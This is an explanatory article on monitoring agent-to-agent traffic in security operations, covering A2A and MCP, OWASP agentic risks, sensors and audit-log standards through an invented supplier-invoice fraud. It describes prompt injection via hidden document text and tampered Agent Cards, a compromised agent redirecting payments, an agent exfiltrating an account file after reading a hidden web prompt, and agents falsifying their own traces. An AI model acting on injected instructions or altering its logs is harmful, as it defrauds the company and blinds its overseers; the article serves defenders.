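# Monitoring traffic between AI agents in security operations

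## What agents send each other and who watches it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or other agents. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search or a payment interface. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page listing the kinds of AI system for which the US standards institute NIST is writing security controls, describes multi-agent systems as groups of agents that act cooperatively "with limited human supervision". The agents cooperate by sending messages. An agent-to-agent call is one agent's request to another for work or information, together with the reply.

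Watching these calls is the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to incidents. Its main tool is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from many machines, correlates them and raises alerts. A typical SIEM rule raises an alert when a successful login follows a run of failed ones, or when a machine connects to an address with a bad reputation. Such rules can miss a great deal that goes wrong when agents hand work to each other, because the logins and connections can still look normal.

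### A supplier invoice

Suppose a company lets an orchestrator handle its supplier invoices. The orchestrator asks a retrieval agent to find each new invoice and extract the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. The orchestrator then sends these details to a supplier-check agent, which decides whether they are in order. If they are, the orchestrator tells a payment agent to pay.

One day the retrieval agent passes on a false bank account. The check agent accepts it because the supplier exists, the amount matches an open order, and the agent's instructions don't require it to compare the account with the one the company used last time. The payment agent then sends the payment. Every login and call succeeds, and each agent has permission for what it does. The company learns of the loss some weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money.

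The false number may have come from the retrieval agent misreading a scan, from hidden text that a fraudster put in the document and that steered the model, or from someone altering the message on its way to the orchestrator. Each case needs a different response, but a log that holds only logins and completed calls looks the same in all three.

### What A2A and MCP standardise

Two open protocols cover different parts of this exchange. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers, takes this division from the A2A specification and adds that the same server often uses both protocols, with an agent receiving a task over A2A and calling MCP servers to complete it.

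Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 froze on 12 March 2026, and in August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. Products still target version 1.0, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list 1.0.0 as the supported protocol for a release of 2 November. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents use it to communicate.

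Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). MCP versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The maintainers plan to release the next on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol Blog, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

A2A versions matter to a SOC because version 1.0 renamed the fields that a log parser would look for. A task that version 0.3 reported as "completed" now has the state "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED", and a request without a version header counts as version 0.3. An organisation partway through the migration will have both forms in its logs, and a detection rule written for one will silently miss the other.

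### One call from start to finish

The call from the orchestrator to the supplier-check agent shows how the parts fit together.

The orchestrator first has to find the other agent. Under A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file that lists its name, its skills, the addresses where it takes requests and the authentication it requires. The orchestrator fetches the card from a fixed path on the agent's domain and uses the first listed address whose transport it supports. It can also get the card from its own configuration or from a registry, but A2A defines no standard registry, so a company with many agents has to build or buy one.

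Clients have reason to be suspicious of a card. In the guide's second part, Ghumare recounts two attacks described by Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor. In one, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker plants instructions in the card's descriptions, which end up in the text that the client's model reads. To detect tampering, A2A uses a digital signature over a standardised form of the card. The Linux Foundation's announcement describes signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", which overstates what they do. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it. Deciding whether that key belongs to an organisation that should be checking suppliers is a separate step, and Ghumare notes that the specification treats it as one.

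The next step is authentication. The card is normally public so that new clients can discover the agent, but the address that takes requests requires a credential. The orchestrator presents one, typically a token in the request header, and the check agent's server accepts or refuses it. In the invoice case, the server is correct to accept it, because the orchestrator is the program it claims to be.

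The orchestrator then sends the check agent an A2A message, which has an identifier and one or more parts. These parts can hold text, files or structured data; here they hold the supplier's name, the amount and the false account number. The check agent's server normally responds by opening a task, the protocol's unit of work, with a task ID. A context ID can group related tasks. For a simple request, the server may reply directly with a message instead of opening a task, so investigators would have no task ID to search for later.

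How long the connection stays open depends on the settings, and sources differ on the default. Ghumare warns that sending a message blocks by default, so the call returns only when the task finishes or needs input. A copy of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* on a third-party site requires the operation to return immediately. A SOC that wants to recognise a normal call by its duration should measure call durations in its own deployment.

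A2A treats a remote agent such as the check agent as opaque. The caller receives a card, a task ID and a series of states, but nothing about the agent's model, memory, plan or tools. To look up the supplier, the check agent sends an MCP request to the company's supplier register. Since the July version, that request names the method and the tool in two HTTP headers, so a gateway (a server that forwards and filters requests) can authorise the call without opening its body. In a sample request from The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), the headers identify a tool call and a tool named "search", while the body contains the search terms and the name and version that the client gives for itself. In the invoice case, the headers would therefore show an ordinary lookup, and the account number, if the agent sent it, would be in the body.

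The same release removed the opening handshake and the session ID from MCP. Each request is now self-contained and any copy of the server can answer it, which makes large deployments easier to run. However, a SOC can no longer use the session ID to group the tool calls of one session. A server that needs continuity can issue its own handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The sample request contains nothing that links it to the A2A task that caused it. Ghumare counts this among the protocol's gaps because one request can cross from A2A into MCP, and developers instrument each layer separately.

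Finally, the check agent replies by attaching its result, which A2A calls an artifact, and moving the task to the completed state. The orchestrator may learn of this by asking repeatedly, holding a stream open or giving the check agent a web address to notify. The sender must deliver each notification at least once and may deliver it twice, so two completion notices for one task do not mean that two checks took place. A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. None of these four states shows whether the answer is right. In the invoice case, the task was marked completed even though the check agent had approved a stranger's bank account.

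### Three ways for it to go wrong

In December 2025, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The list gives security teams a shared vocabulary for these problems, and three of its ten categories concern traffic between agents.

Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) is a weakness in the channel between agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarises it as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents, made possible by weak authentication or integrity checks. An example would be the retrieval agent reading the invoice correctly, but someone on the internal network changing the account number before the message reached the orchestrator. If both agents kept the message content, their records would show different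 account numbers.

A rogue agent (ASI10) is an agent that acts outside its authorized purpose, whether through compromise or through its own behaviour. Suppose hidden text in an earlier document has compromised the retrieval agent, which has since replaced the bank account on every large invoice. The problem is the sender, since the channel is secure, the credentials are genuine and the messages arrive exactly as sent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as acting "maliciously while appearing legitimate", but malice seems too narrow a test. Microsoft's wording also covers agents that drift into harmful behaviour, and to a SOC, a compromised agent and a drifting one can look much alike.

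A cascading failure (ASI08) is a fault or compromise in one agent that spreads through others and grows in effect. Adversa AI, a security vendor, quotes OWASP as saying that the category concerns the propagation and amplification of faults "rather than their origin". This can happen without an attacker. Suppose the retrieval agent misreads two digits, and the check agent approves the account and writes it into the supplier register as verified. Next month the retrieval agent misreads another invoice in the same way, and the check agent finds a match in the register and approves it with more confidence. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* lists such feedback loops among the symptoms OWASP describes, along with rapid propagation and spread from one customer's systems to another's.

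The original story of one false account and one payment is a cascading failure if the term is defined loosely, because the fault passed through three agents and grew from a wrong string of digits into lost money. The phrase "system-wide impact" in Microsoft's summary hardly describes a single payment. The looser definition is more useful to a SOC, since a team that waits for system-wide impact will recognize a cascading failure late.

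The scope of ASI07 is also unclear. Microsoft's wording excludes authentic messages with false contents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* includes missing "semantic validation", a failure to check whether a message's contents make sense. By that standard, the check agent's uncritical acceptance of the account is an ASI07 weakness even though nobody tampered with the message. The broader definition covers the missing check that would have stopped the payment, but it also makes almost any bad hand-over a communication problem. Incidents are easier to classify if ASI07 is limited to messages that someone has forged or altered.

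A problem in one category easily leads to problems in others. An attacker forges a message to the retrieval agent (ASI07). The agent stores an instruction from the message and keeps following it, so it now works for the attacker with its own valid credentials (ASI10). Its false account numbers pass through the check agent into the supplier register, and other agents copy them from there (ASI08). Securing the channel at this point stops new forgeries but leaves the compromised agent running, and switching off that agent still leaves the false entries in the register. A SOC that treats the incident as belonging to only one category will leave the other two problems unfixed.

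How common these problems are is a separate question. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario insist that the risks are "not theoretical". They cite a case of a rogue agent, which went badly wrong at the software company Replit, but no cases of insecure communication or cascading failures.

### What the SOC has to find out

When the real supplier complains, the SOC has three questions to answer: what happened, on whose authority, and what else is affected.

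To find out what happened, the team has to trace the account number back from the payment, through the check, to the retrieval agent and the document it read, and find the first place where the number was wrong. A list of successful calls shows the order of events but not where the error occurred, so someone must compare each agent's input with its output.

The question of authority concerns the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority for an action passed. The bank has a record of the payment agent's credential, but the SOC also needs to know who told that agent to pay and which person or policy authorised the orchestrator. In A2A, an agent that lacks a credential or a human approval can put its task into a state called AUTH_REQUIRED, and a caller that is itself working for someone else can pass the request further up the chain. Ghumare stresses that the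 state by itself authorises nothing, and that a credential obtained during one interruption does not necessarily cover later messages on the same task. A log in which a task enters that state and later completes is therefore weak evidence that anyone with the right to approve the payment did so, and the approval needs to be recorded separately.

The third question is usually the most urgent, since more payments may be on their way. The false account number may be in the supplier register, in an agent's memory or in tasks that other orchestrators started. A2A can list tasks, filtered by context or state, but the specification requires the check agent's server to return only those the authenticated caller may see. If the SOC queries with the invoice orchestrator's credential, it will normally get that orchestrator's tasks and miss those that another department's orchestrator sent to the same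 check agent. Even if the SOC could list every task, A2A has no filter for bank account numbers.

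## How agent traffic differs from ordinary internal traffic

Agents in one company call each other over the internal network. This is east-west traffic, which runs between systems inside an organisation, while north-south traffic crosses its edge. East-west traffic is much older than agents. Many large applications consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and constantly call one another, and SOCs have sensors and rules for these calls. Agent calls mostly travel as the same kind of web request, so the sensors still record them, but an investigator learns less from the records.

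### Services and agents compared

Ordinary services are less steady than NetFoundry's *Your Segmentation Was Built for North-South Traffic* suggests. The article, from a company that sells network access controls, roughly contrasts services that call each other in fixed patterns with agents that don't. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) analyses how Meta's services connect. The company adds hundreds of services on an average day and retires about as many, according to Abhishek Tiwari's *Microservice Architecture of Meta*.

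Agent traffic differs from ordinary internal traffic mainly in what determines who calls whom. Developers write a microservice's possible calls into its code, so a new connection between two services usually follows a software release. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* that the pattern in a multi-agent system also depends on the agents' reasoning and on what models and tools return. An orchestrator handling an odd invoice may consult a contracts agent it has never called before, with no preceding software release. Alerting on every new connection would therefore be noisy, though it still makes sense for a payment agent that should only ever have one caller.

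A conventional payment service expects an account number in one field and treats the "notes" field as text, but an agent may read the same note as an instruction. Attackers have long smuggled commands into ordinary services, but to do so they need a software flaw, which someone can patch. Agents normally act on what they read, so even a well-formed message can change what the receiving agent does next.

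Microservices often pass on a user's identity, but their code limits what they do with it, whereas an agent chooses its actions while holding a person's permissions or those of a service account that it shares with other agents. OAuth, a common protocol for delegated access, lets a token identify the client program separately from the user, but that distinction is lost when an agent reuses a person's token or the log drops the client field. ATARC's *Securing the Agentic State* (2026), a guide for US federal agencies from a working group of officials and industry members, is therefore too sweeping when it warns that OAuth "can't distinguish agent actions from human actions in audit trails". Salesforce's early logs had a similar gap, according to *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a wiki summary of a 2026 talk by two members of the company's security operations centre. The logs recorded what had happened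 without linking the user to the agent, so analysts could not tell a heavy user from a compromised agent.

The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity and record whom it acts for. Forrester's *Identiverse 2026 Recap* recommends delegating authority to a uniquely identified agent rather than letting it impersonate a user. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, describes credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner.

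How long that identity should last is an open question. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. A task-long identity makes it easy to separate one job from another, but leaves the SOC almost no history to compare new behaviour against. A fixed identity has the opposite trade-off. Cloud functions can also start and finish within seconds, but an orchestrator can create a sub-agent mid-task and give it instructions that exist nowhere else. Kovrr, a vendor of AI governance software, warns in *Single-Agent Monitoring Records Nodes, Not Edges* (2026) that such sub-agents may finish before any monitoring cycle observes them. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured a related problem in *Detecting Shadow AI*. A detector that scans Windows computers for unapproved agents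 caught an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three.

There are good measurements of the timing of agent traffic, at least from a laboratory. Lamagna and colleagues had teams of four agents discuss a task under three arrangements, each run 500 times, and timed the requests that reached a shared model. When the agents took turns, the median gap between requests was 4.49 seconds. When one agent proposed an answer and the others reviewed it simultaneously, the median gap fell to 0.40 milliseconds, and about 55% of gaps were shorter than 50 milliseconds. When every agent messaged every other, the mean number of requests per run roughly doubled, from 14 to 30.

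A rule that alerts on sudden bursts would fire at every round of reviews unless the SOC knew how the agents were arranged. Even in the slower traffic, with gaps above 50 milliseconds, the data ruled out the standard textbook model, in which requests arrive independently at a constant average rate. The exact figures will not apply at other companies, since the experiment used one small model, one kind of task and a single machine. It also timed requests to the model, not messages between agents. Microservices also produce bursts, but an agent team's bursts change when someone changes how the agents consult each other.

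Finally, the two kinds of traffic differ in what counts as an error. When a conventional service fails, it usually returns an error code, times out or slows down. Kovrr notes that a model endpoint returns a success code even when the model outputs a false fact, tries to call a function that doesn't exist or stops halfway through a task. Ordinary services can also return wrong data with a success code, but operators can often test for that because the same input should give the same output. They have no fixed answer to compare with a judgement like the check agent's.

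### One payment, five sensors

When the orchestrator instructs the payment agent to pay, the call may leave records in five places. A flow record summarises the network connection without its content, while a network sensor that decrypts traffic reads the content too. A service mesh, which is a layer of small proxies that carry calls between programs, keeps a log similar to a gateway's. The identity provider, which issues and checks credentials, may hold another record. An agent's own trace records one task, divided into steps called spans.

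The values below are invented. The supplier's usual account ends in 2209 and the false one in 7731.

| Sensor | What it might record | Could it reveal the false account? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record | 10.4.2.17 to 10.4.3.8, port 443; 09:14:07 to 09:14:10; 3,912 bytes sent, 1,204 received | No |
| Decrypting network sensor | POST request; "Pay invoice 4471"; EUR 18,400; account ending 7731 | **Yes**, if someone compares the account with the usual one |
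| Service-mesh or gateway log | invoice-orchestrator to payment-agent; POST; status 200; 2.9 seconds; policy result "allow" | Not unless it also stores message bodies |
| Identity-provider log | 09:02:41; client invoice-orchestrator; audience payment-agent; scope payments.create; token issued | No |
| Orchestrator's own trace | Trace 8f3c; span "pay supplier"; account ending 7731, from retrieval agent; supplier check "approved" | **Yes**, on the same condition, if it stores inputs and outputs |

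If the agents run on separate machines and logging is on, the flow log of a virtual private cloud (VPC) will contain a call like this one, although NetFoundry describes such calls as connections that "nobody will see in a VPC flow log". But the log won't help identify the payment as wrong. Account numbers from the same country normally have the same number of digits, so the correct payment would have produced the same byte counts.

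The identity provider issued the token more than eleven minutes before the payment, and the orchestrator may have used it for several other calls in that time. The identity provider's log shows that the orchestrator had permission to create payments that morning, but may contain no entry for this payment.

The trace and the decrypted call both contain the account number, but nothing in either record marks it as unusual. A person or a rule has to know that the supplier's account ended in 2209 last time. Unlike the decrypted call, the trace can lead an investigator back to the retrieval agent's reply, and from there to the invoice itself if the retrieval agent also kept a trace. But the orchestrator writes the trace of its own work, while the decrypting sensor is independent of it. The sensor needs the encryption keys or a place in the middle of the connection, and it accumulates a copy of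 every supplier's bank details.

### What no call log shows

Agents can influence each other through shared data, such as the supplier register, without either one calling the other. If a purchasing agent in another department reads the false account three weeks after the check agent wrote it, the logs contain two seemingly unrelated tool calls to a database. To connect them, the SOC has to know which entry the check agent changed and which version of it the purchasing agent received.

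When agents communicate through a queue, the sender leaves a job on a server and the receiver collects it later, so the flow records show both agents connecting to the queue server but not to each other. Analysts can recover the link if both agents log the message's identifier. Shared files and shared memory also connect agents indirectly. An agent's memory is often a searchable store of notes, and an agent that retrieves a note may have no record of which agent wrote it.

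Kovrr adds wikis, ticket systems, caches and stores of built software to the list, and the agents in the July 2026 incident used one of these stores as a message board. Kovrr sensibly suggests that companies list every store that more than one agent can reach. That list will be long, but a SOC could start with stores whose contents agents treat as verified, such as the supplier register.

In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded a harmless case of this kind of influence. They monitored six software-development agents at the operating-system level and found agents delaying each other because they needed the same locked files. A log of messages between the agents would not have shown the cause of the delays.

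Some sub-agents run inside the same program as their orchestrator, so a hand-over between them is a function call in memory and never crosses the network. The program still sends requests to its model, but they all come from one address and may use one credential. If the model runs on the same machine, those requests also stay off the network. MCP can work locally too. The agent starts a tool server as a separate process and exchanges messages with it over standard streams, the text channels that an operating system gives each program. Monitoring on the machine can then show that the server started, but a network sensor can't record the messages.

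If the company in the invoice example ran all its agents inside one program, with a local model, a network sensor might record only the supplier lookup and the final instruction to the bank. By the time the program sent that instruction, the mistake would have passed through every agent. Only a trace from inside the program, or a probe on the same machine that can read the program's memory or function calls, could show the hand-overs between agents.

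### ATARC's 7.4 million events

ATARC projects that 1,000 agents can generate 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times as many as human users. That is 7,400 events per agent per day, or about one every 12 seconds if the agents run around the clock and about one every four seconds if they run eight hours a day.

The figure is a projection, and the guide's text gives no assumptions about working hours, tools used or credential lifetimes. Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), a commentary by the guide's lead author and a co-chair of the working group, says the task group "calculated" the number and compared it with "an equivalent human population". It doesn't give the inputs either. Dividing 7.4 million by 148 gives 50,000 human events a day, or 50 per person if the comparison is with 1,000 people.

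The commentary also describes an agent as an entity that "authenticates millions of times a day", although its own figure is 7,400 per agent. ATARC calls the scale challenge "exponential, not linear", but one ratio can't show exponential growth. The group's industry members include employees of Ping Identity, Yubico and ID.me, which sell identity products. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their employers' business doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the calculation.

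How easily an agent could reach ATARC's figure of 7,400 a day depends largely on what counts as an authentication event. An agent that obtains a new token every five minutes for each system it uses would obtain 288 tokens per system per day, so it would have to use about 26 systems continuously to reach 7,400. If every call counts as an event, 7,400 is much easier to reach. In the turn-taking arrangement that Lamagna and colleagues measured, the mean gap between model requests was 4.83 seconds. At that rate, a team of four agents would make nearly 18,000 requests a day, or about 4,500 per agent. In the arrangement where every agent messages every other, the rate would produce about 20,000 per agent. ATARC's figure lies between these two, but few agents have work to do every minute of the day.

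Another vendor's estimate is very close, but the two calculations are unrelated. Okta's *Are you AI-ready?* assumes 5,000 agent operations a minute in a busy company, or 7.2 million a day. Okta counts operations rather than authentications, and it derived its rate from the limits that model providers place on their customers, which show how much traffic is allowed rather than how much occurs.

Production figures are lower per agent. Sobti's *How Agentforce Runs Secure AI Agents at 11 Million Calls Per Day* reports 11 million daily calls across production environments on Salesforce's agent platform, and *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* reports more than 12,000 active agents a day on the platform, which suggests roughly 900 calls per agent per day, about an eighth of ATARC's rate. The comparison is rough because both numbers come from Salesforce staff and may not cover the same period or count the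 same agents. One call can also trigger several authentications in other systems, and eight per call would account for the difference.

A rate of 7,400 events a day is believable for a busy agent that authenticates at every step, but there is no good evidence that it is typical. A company planning its log capacity would do better to run its own agents for a week and count token requests and calls separately. It should also measure peak rates, because agent traffic arrives unevenly and an average hides the peaks. For example, 7.4 million events a day averages 86 a second.

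### The wire or the trace

With this many records, a SOC has to decide which to rely on, and vendors give conflicting advice. TechRadar's *Rethinking data center defense for AI threats*, by the chief product officer of the network-monitoring company ExtraHop, argues that logs are easily altered, whereas an attacker on a compromised machine "cannot alter what the wire has already seen". Steven Schiffer makes a similar case for microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones and controls the traffic between them. Schiffer, a security architect at Akamai, which sells microsegmentation, argues that application logs record what an agent intended while network data shows the connections it actually made.

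In *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?*, Shapira (2026) argues that trust between agents exists only while a chain of calls is running and leaves only fragments in each platform's logs. He wants instrumentation in the orchestration layer, where one agent hands work to another. Shapira isn't a neutral party, since he is the chief technology officer of Reco, a security vendor.

Advocates of network monitoring are right that its records are independent of the agents. If the payment agent's trace has no entry for 09:14 but a flow record shows a connection to the bank at that time, the flow record is better evidence that something happened. A compromised agent that can edit its own trace usually can't access the sensor's records. But Schiffer goes too far in calling flow logs an "unalterable forensic timeline", since someone administers the system that stores them. An attacker can also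 use a shared file instead of altering network traffic. And an accurate network record can contain a false message, as it did with the invoice.

Academic work offers some evidence that a sensor can learn about agents' activity without decrypting their traffic. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, shows bursts near the start of each basic step an agent takes. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes 3,970 encrypted captures from teams of two to five agents, and reports that different kinds of task leave distinct patterns of packet size and timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) also finds recognisable fingerprints in encrypted agent traffic, which it treats as a danger to users' privacy. A SOC might use such patterns to notice when an agent starts a kind of work it doesn't normally do.

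Canale and Soulis found a limit to this approach. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't an AI model, and that the structure of processes and connections alone can't separate the two. They tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, five times each. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. Their detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test was small and they built the detector themselves, but the failure of the simple rules supports their argument. It doesn't contradict the traffic studies, which use much finer detail than whether a program connects somewhere and runs commands. Either way, the patterns can help identify the kind of work going on, but not which bank account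 is in the message.

Decryption narrows the dispute considerably, because messages often include the sender's goal. AgentSight, a tool by Zheng and colleagues, works on the machine where the agent runs. It collects the agent's exchanges with its model in readable form from the encryption library and matches them with the operating system's record of the agent's actions. They argue that application traces capture intent but miss whatever an agent does through a single shell command, while system monitoring captures actions but not the reasons for them.

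In one test of AgentSight, an agent had the task of downloading and building a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the machine's account file and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The test covered one staged attack and gave no count of false alarms, so it supports combining the two views but doesn't show how often that would work. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three kinds of task. It runs on the machine it monitors, so an attacker with full control of that machine could probably interfere with it.

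The delegation problem Shapira describes remains even when traffic is decrypted. The sensor can read "Pay invoice 4471", but the message may not show which person or policy authorised the orchestrator's request. A trace can link the steps if every agent passes on the same identifier, but a compromised agent may falsify its trace. Kovrr usefully suggests looking for discrepancies, such as an agent reporting an action that the target system never recorded, or a target recording a call that no agent reports.

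For a SOC with a limited budget, it seems reasonable to start with traces of every hand-over and independent records at the systems where mistakes are expensive, such as the bank connection and the supplier register. Flow records can cover the rest, mainly to catch agents that bypass the trace. Comparing these sources would expose a hidden payment or an invented one. It would not have exposed the false bank account, because every record showed the same one. To detect that, the SOC needs the supplier's old account number from a source that the agents can't change.

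## What standards and official guidance say to record

A trace of every hand-over helps investigators only if each agent records the right information, and no official document yet lists what that is. The closest is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Several technical drafts go into more detail, but most are unfinished and they disagree on important points.

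### The six-agency guidance

The guidance is finished, but it consists of recommendations. For traffic between agents, the agencies mainly recommend "unified audit logs for all inter-agent interactions". They also recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, and auditing regularly for impersonation, misconfiguration and gradual drift. They want operators to monitor agents' internal processes as well as their inputs and outputs, including user prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions.

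The advice on delegation is harder to apply. The agencies would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". A grant chain is a record of who gave authority to whom. Read literally, this allows an agent to delegate without approval as long as the grant expires and someone records it. The agencies probably meant that every delegation needs approval, an expiry time and a record, which is also the safer rule for a payment agent.

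One scenario in the guidance closely resembles the false invoice. Planning, retrieval and execution agents make an error while working together on a task such as approving payments, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused it. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then approves payments with the agent's excessive privileges. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. A unified log would help a great deal in the first scenario, but it wouldn't expose the procurement attack unless it also recorded what prompted the agent to act and on whose authority.

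The agencies address their advice on unified logs to developers and vendors, and most of their advice on monitoring to vendors and operators. A company that buys its agents will struggle to add missing log entries later, so it should ask for the entries it needs before signing the contract.

The guidance specifies no fields or identifiers, and it doesn't define "unified", which could mean one format, one storage location or both. Two vendors could follow the guidance and still produce logs that a SOC can't join, for example because one identifies a job by its task ID and the other by a conversation ID.

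### NIST's general control and its missing overlay

Control AU-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. The catalogue is final, and it applies to agents as it does to any other software.

A record of the false payment could meet all six AU-3 requirements by showing a payment instruction at 09:14:07 on the payment agent's server, sent by the orchestrator and completed successfully, with both agents' identities. But the investigator could not trace the payment back to the retrieval agent from those six items, because AU-3 describes what to record about a single event and the SOC has to connect several.

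NIST can adapt its controls to a particular kind of system through an overlay, a document that selects controls and explains how to apply them. It is developing a series of AI overlays called COSAiS. In October 2026 it renamed the project COSIS, because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". At the start of December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed multi-agent systems only as a proposed use case. The project had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no draft for multi-agent systems. A US agency that has to apply SP 800-53 to a team of agents therefore has to decide for itself which additional fields to record.

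### Formats for the log entries

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs emit logs, metrics and traces of their own activity. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises the field names for a span in which a program invokes an agent. Each such span must name the operation and the model provider, and should give the agent's ID and version, the requested model and a conversation ID, where these exist. Recording message content is opt-in, so a company that keeps the recommended settings will not have the account number in its traces.

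The required and recommended fields for a call to a remote agent don't identify the calling agent, the person who started the task, the delegated authority or any policy decision. An investigator can usually find the caller through the parent span, which records the step that triggered the call. A company that wants to record the rest has to add its own fields.

The conventions have the status "Development", so they can still change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the provider field, and version 1.41 split the agent-call span into one form for remote agents and another for agents inside the same program. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, another vendor. OpenTelemetry also tells developers whose tools follow version 1.36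 or earlier not to change the default output yet. A SOC may therefore receive the old and new forms at once, as with A2A's renamed task states, and has to write its detection rules for both.

OpenTelemetry was built to help people who run software find out why it is slow or broken, while security teams often use the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a common format for security events. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, part of an unfinished observability standard, contains a sample OCSF record in which a planner agent delegates a task to an executor agent. The record has the time, both agents' names, a trace ID, a span ID, the planner's version and model, and a short text headed "reasoning". It has no message content, policy decision or outcome. The user field holds the planner, labelled as an AI agent, and the person who started the task doesn't appear in the record. The planner's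 version, model and reasoning are in a section called "unmapped", for data with no standard OCSF field, so a SIEM rule that reads only the standard fields would miss them.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) covers control as well as logging. Its contributors, including two people from the agent-security vendor Zenity, launched it as an independent project, and OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* now lists it as part of OWASP's GenAI Security Project. (Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same abbreviation.) Under ACS, an agent reports its steps to a separate program, the Guardian Agent, which can allow, deny or modify a step and can also ask for approval or defer the decision. This gives the SOC a record of the policy decision, which OpenTelemetry's agent spans don't include.

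How much else the SOC gets depends on which parts of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) a product implements. Pillar Security, a contributor, dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026, and the project describes 0.1 as a public preview. Under conformance rules that a contributor proposed that month, the mandatory core covers the start and end of a session, the user's message or other trigger, tool calls with their results, and the agent's response. Reporting the start and end of a sub-agent is only recommended, and emitting trace events for a SIEM belongs to an optional profile, ACS-Trace. A product could therefore conform without sending the SOC anything. ACS also lacks built-in support for A2A clients, which the project's roadmap places in version 1.

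*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives the most detailed list of fields. It proposes twelve mandatory fields for every record, including the agent's ID and version, the type of action, the outcome and when the record was written relative to the action. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless renewed or replaced, and the current version expires in February 2027. Sharif argues that no standard exists for how autonomous agents should log their activities. Sharif works for CyberSecAI and is proposing a standard to fill that gap, but the state of the other documents supports the claim.

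### A minimum record

A SOC can't wait for these drafts to be finalized, but it can combine them. For the invoice case, recording ten fields per call would be enough.

| Field | What to write down | What the SOC can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end, in one time zone | Did the check finish before the payment began? |
| Trace and parent-span IDs | The task, and the step that caused this call | Which invoice led to this payment? |
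| Caller and callee | A separate identity for each agent | Which agent should we stop? |
| Agent and model version | Code, instructions and model | Did the errors start with an update? |
| Initiating person | The person, or the approved policy and its owner | Who wanted this payment made? |
| Delegation chain and scope | Each grant, with its limits and expiry | Could the orchestrator order a payment this large? |
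| Message | Content, or a digest of it | Where did the account number change? |
| Tools and data touched | Documents and entries read or written, with versions | What else has the false number reached? |
| Policy decision | Allow or deny, and the rule applied | Did a control fail, or was there none? |
| Outcome | Technical status, and the answer given | What did the next agent rely on? |

A digest is a short string that a program computes from a message and that changes if anyone alters the message.

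The caller and callee fields depend on each agent having its own identity, which Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend in the NIST blog post *Back to the Future*. The six agencies recommend authenticating calls between agents with mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, "to ensure non-repudiation". Mutual TLS identifies both ends of the connection but puts no lasting signature on individual messages, so the payment agent couldn't use it later to prove to an auditor what the orchestrator had asked for.

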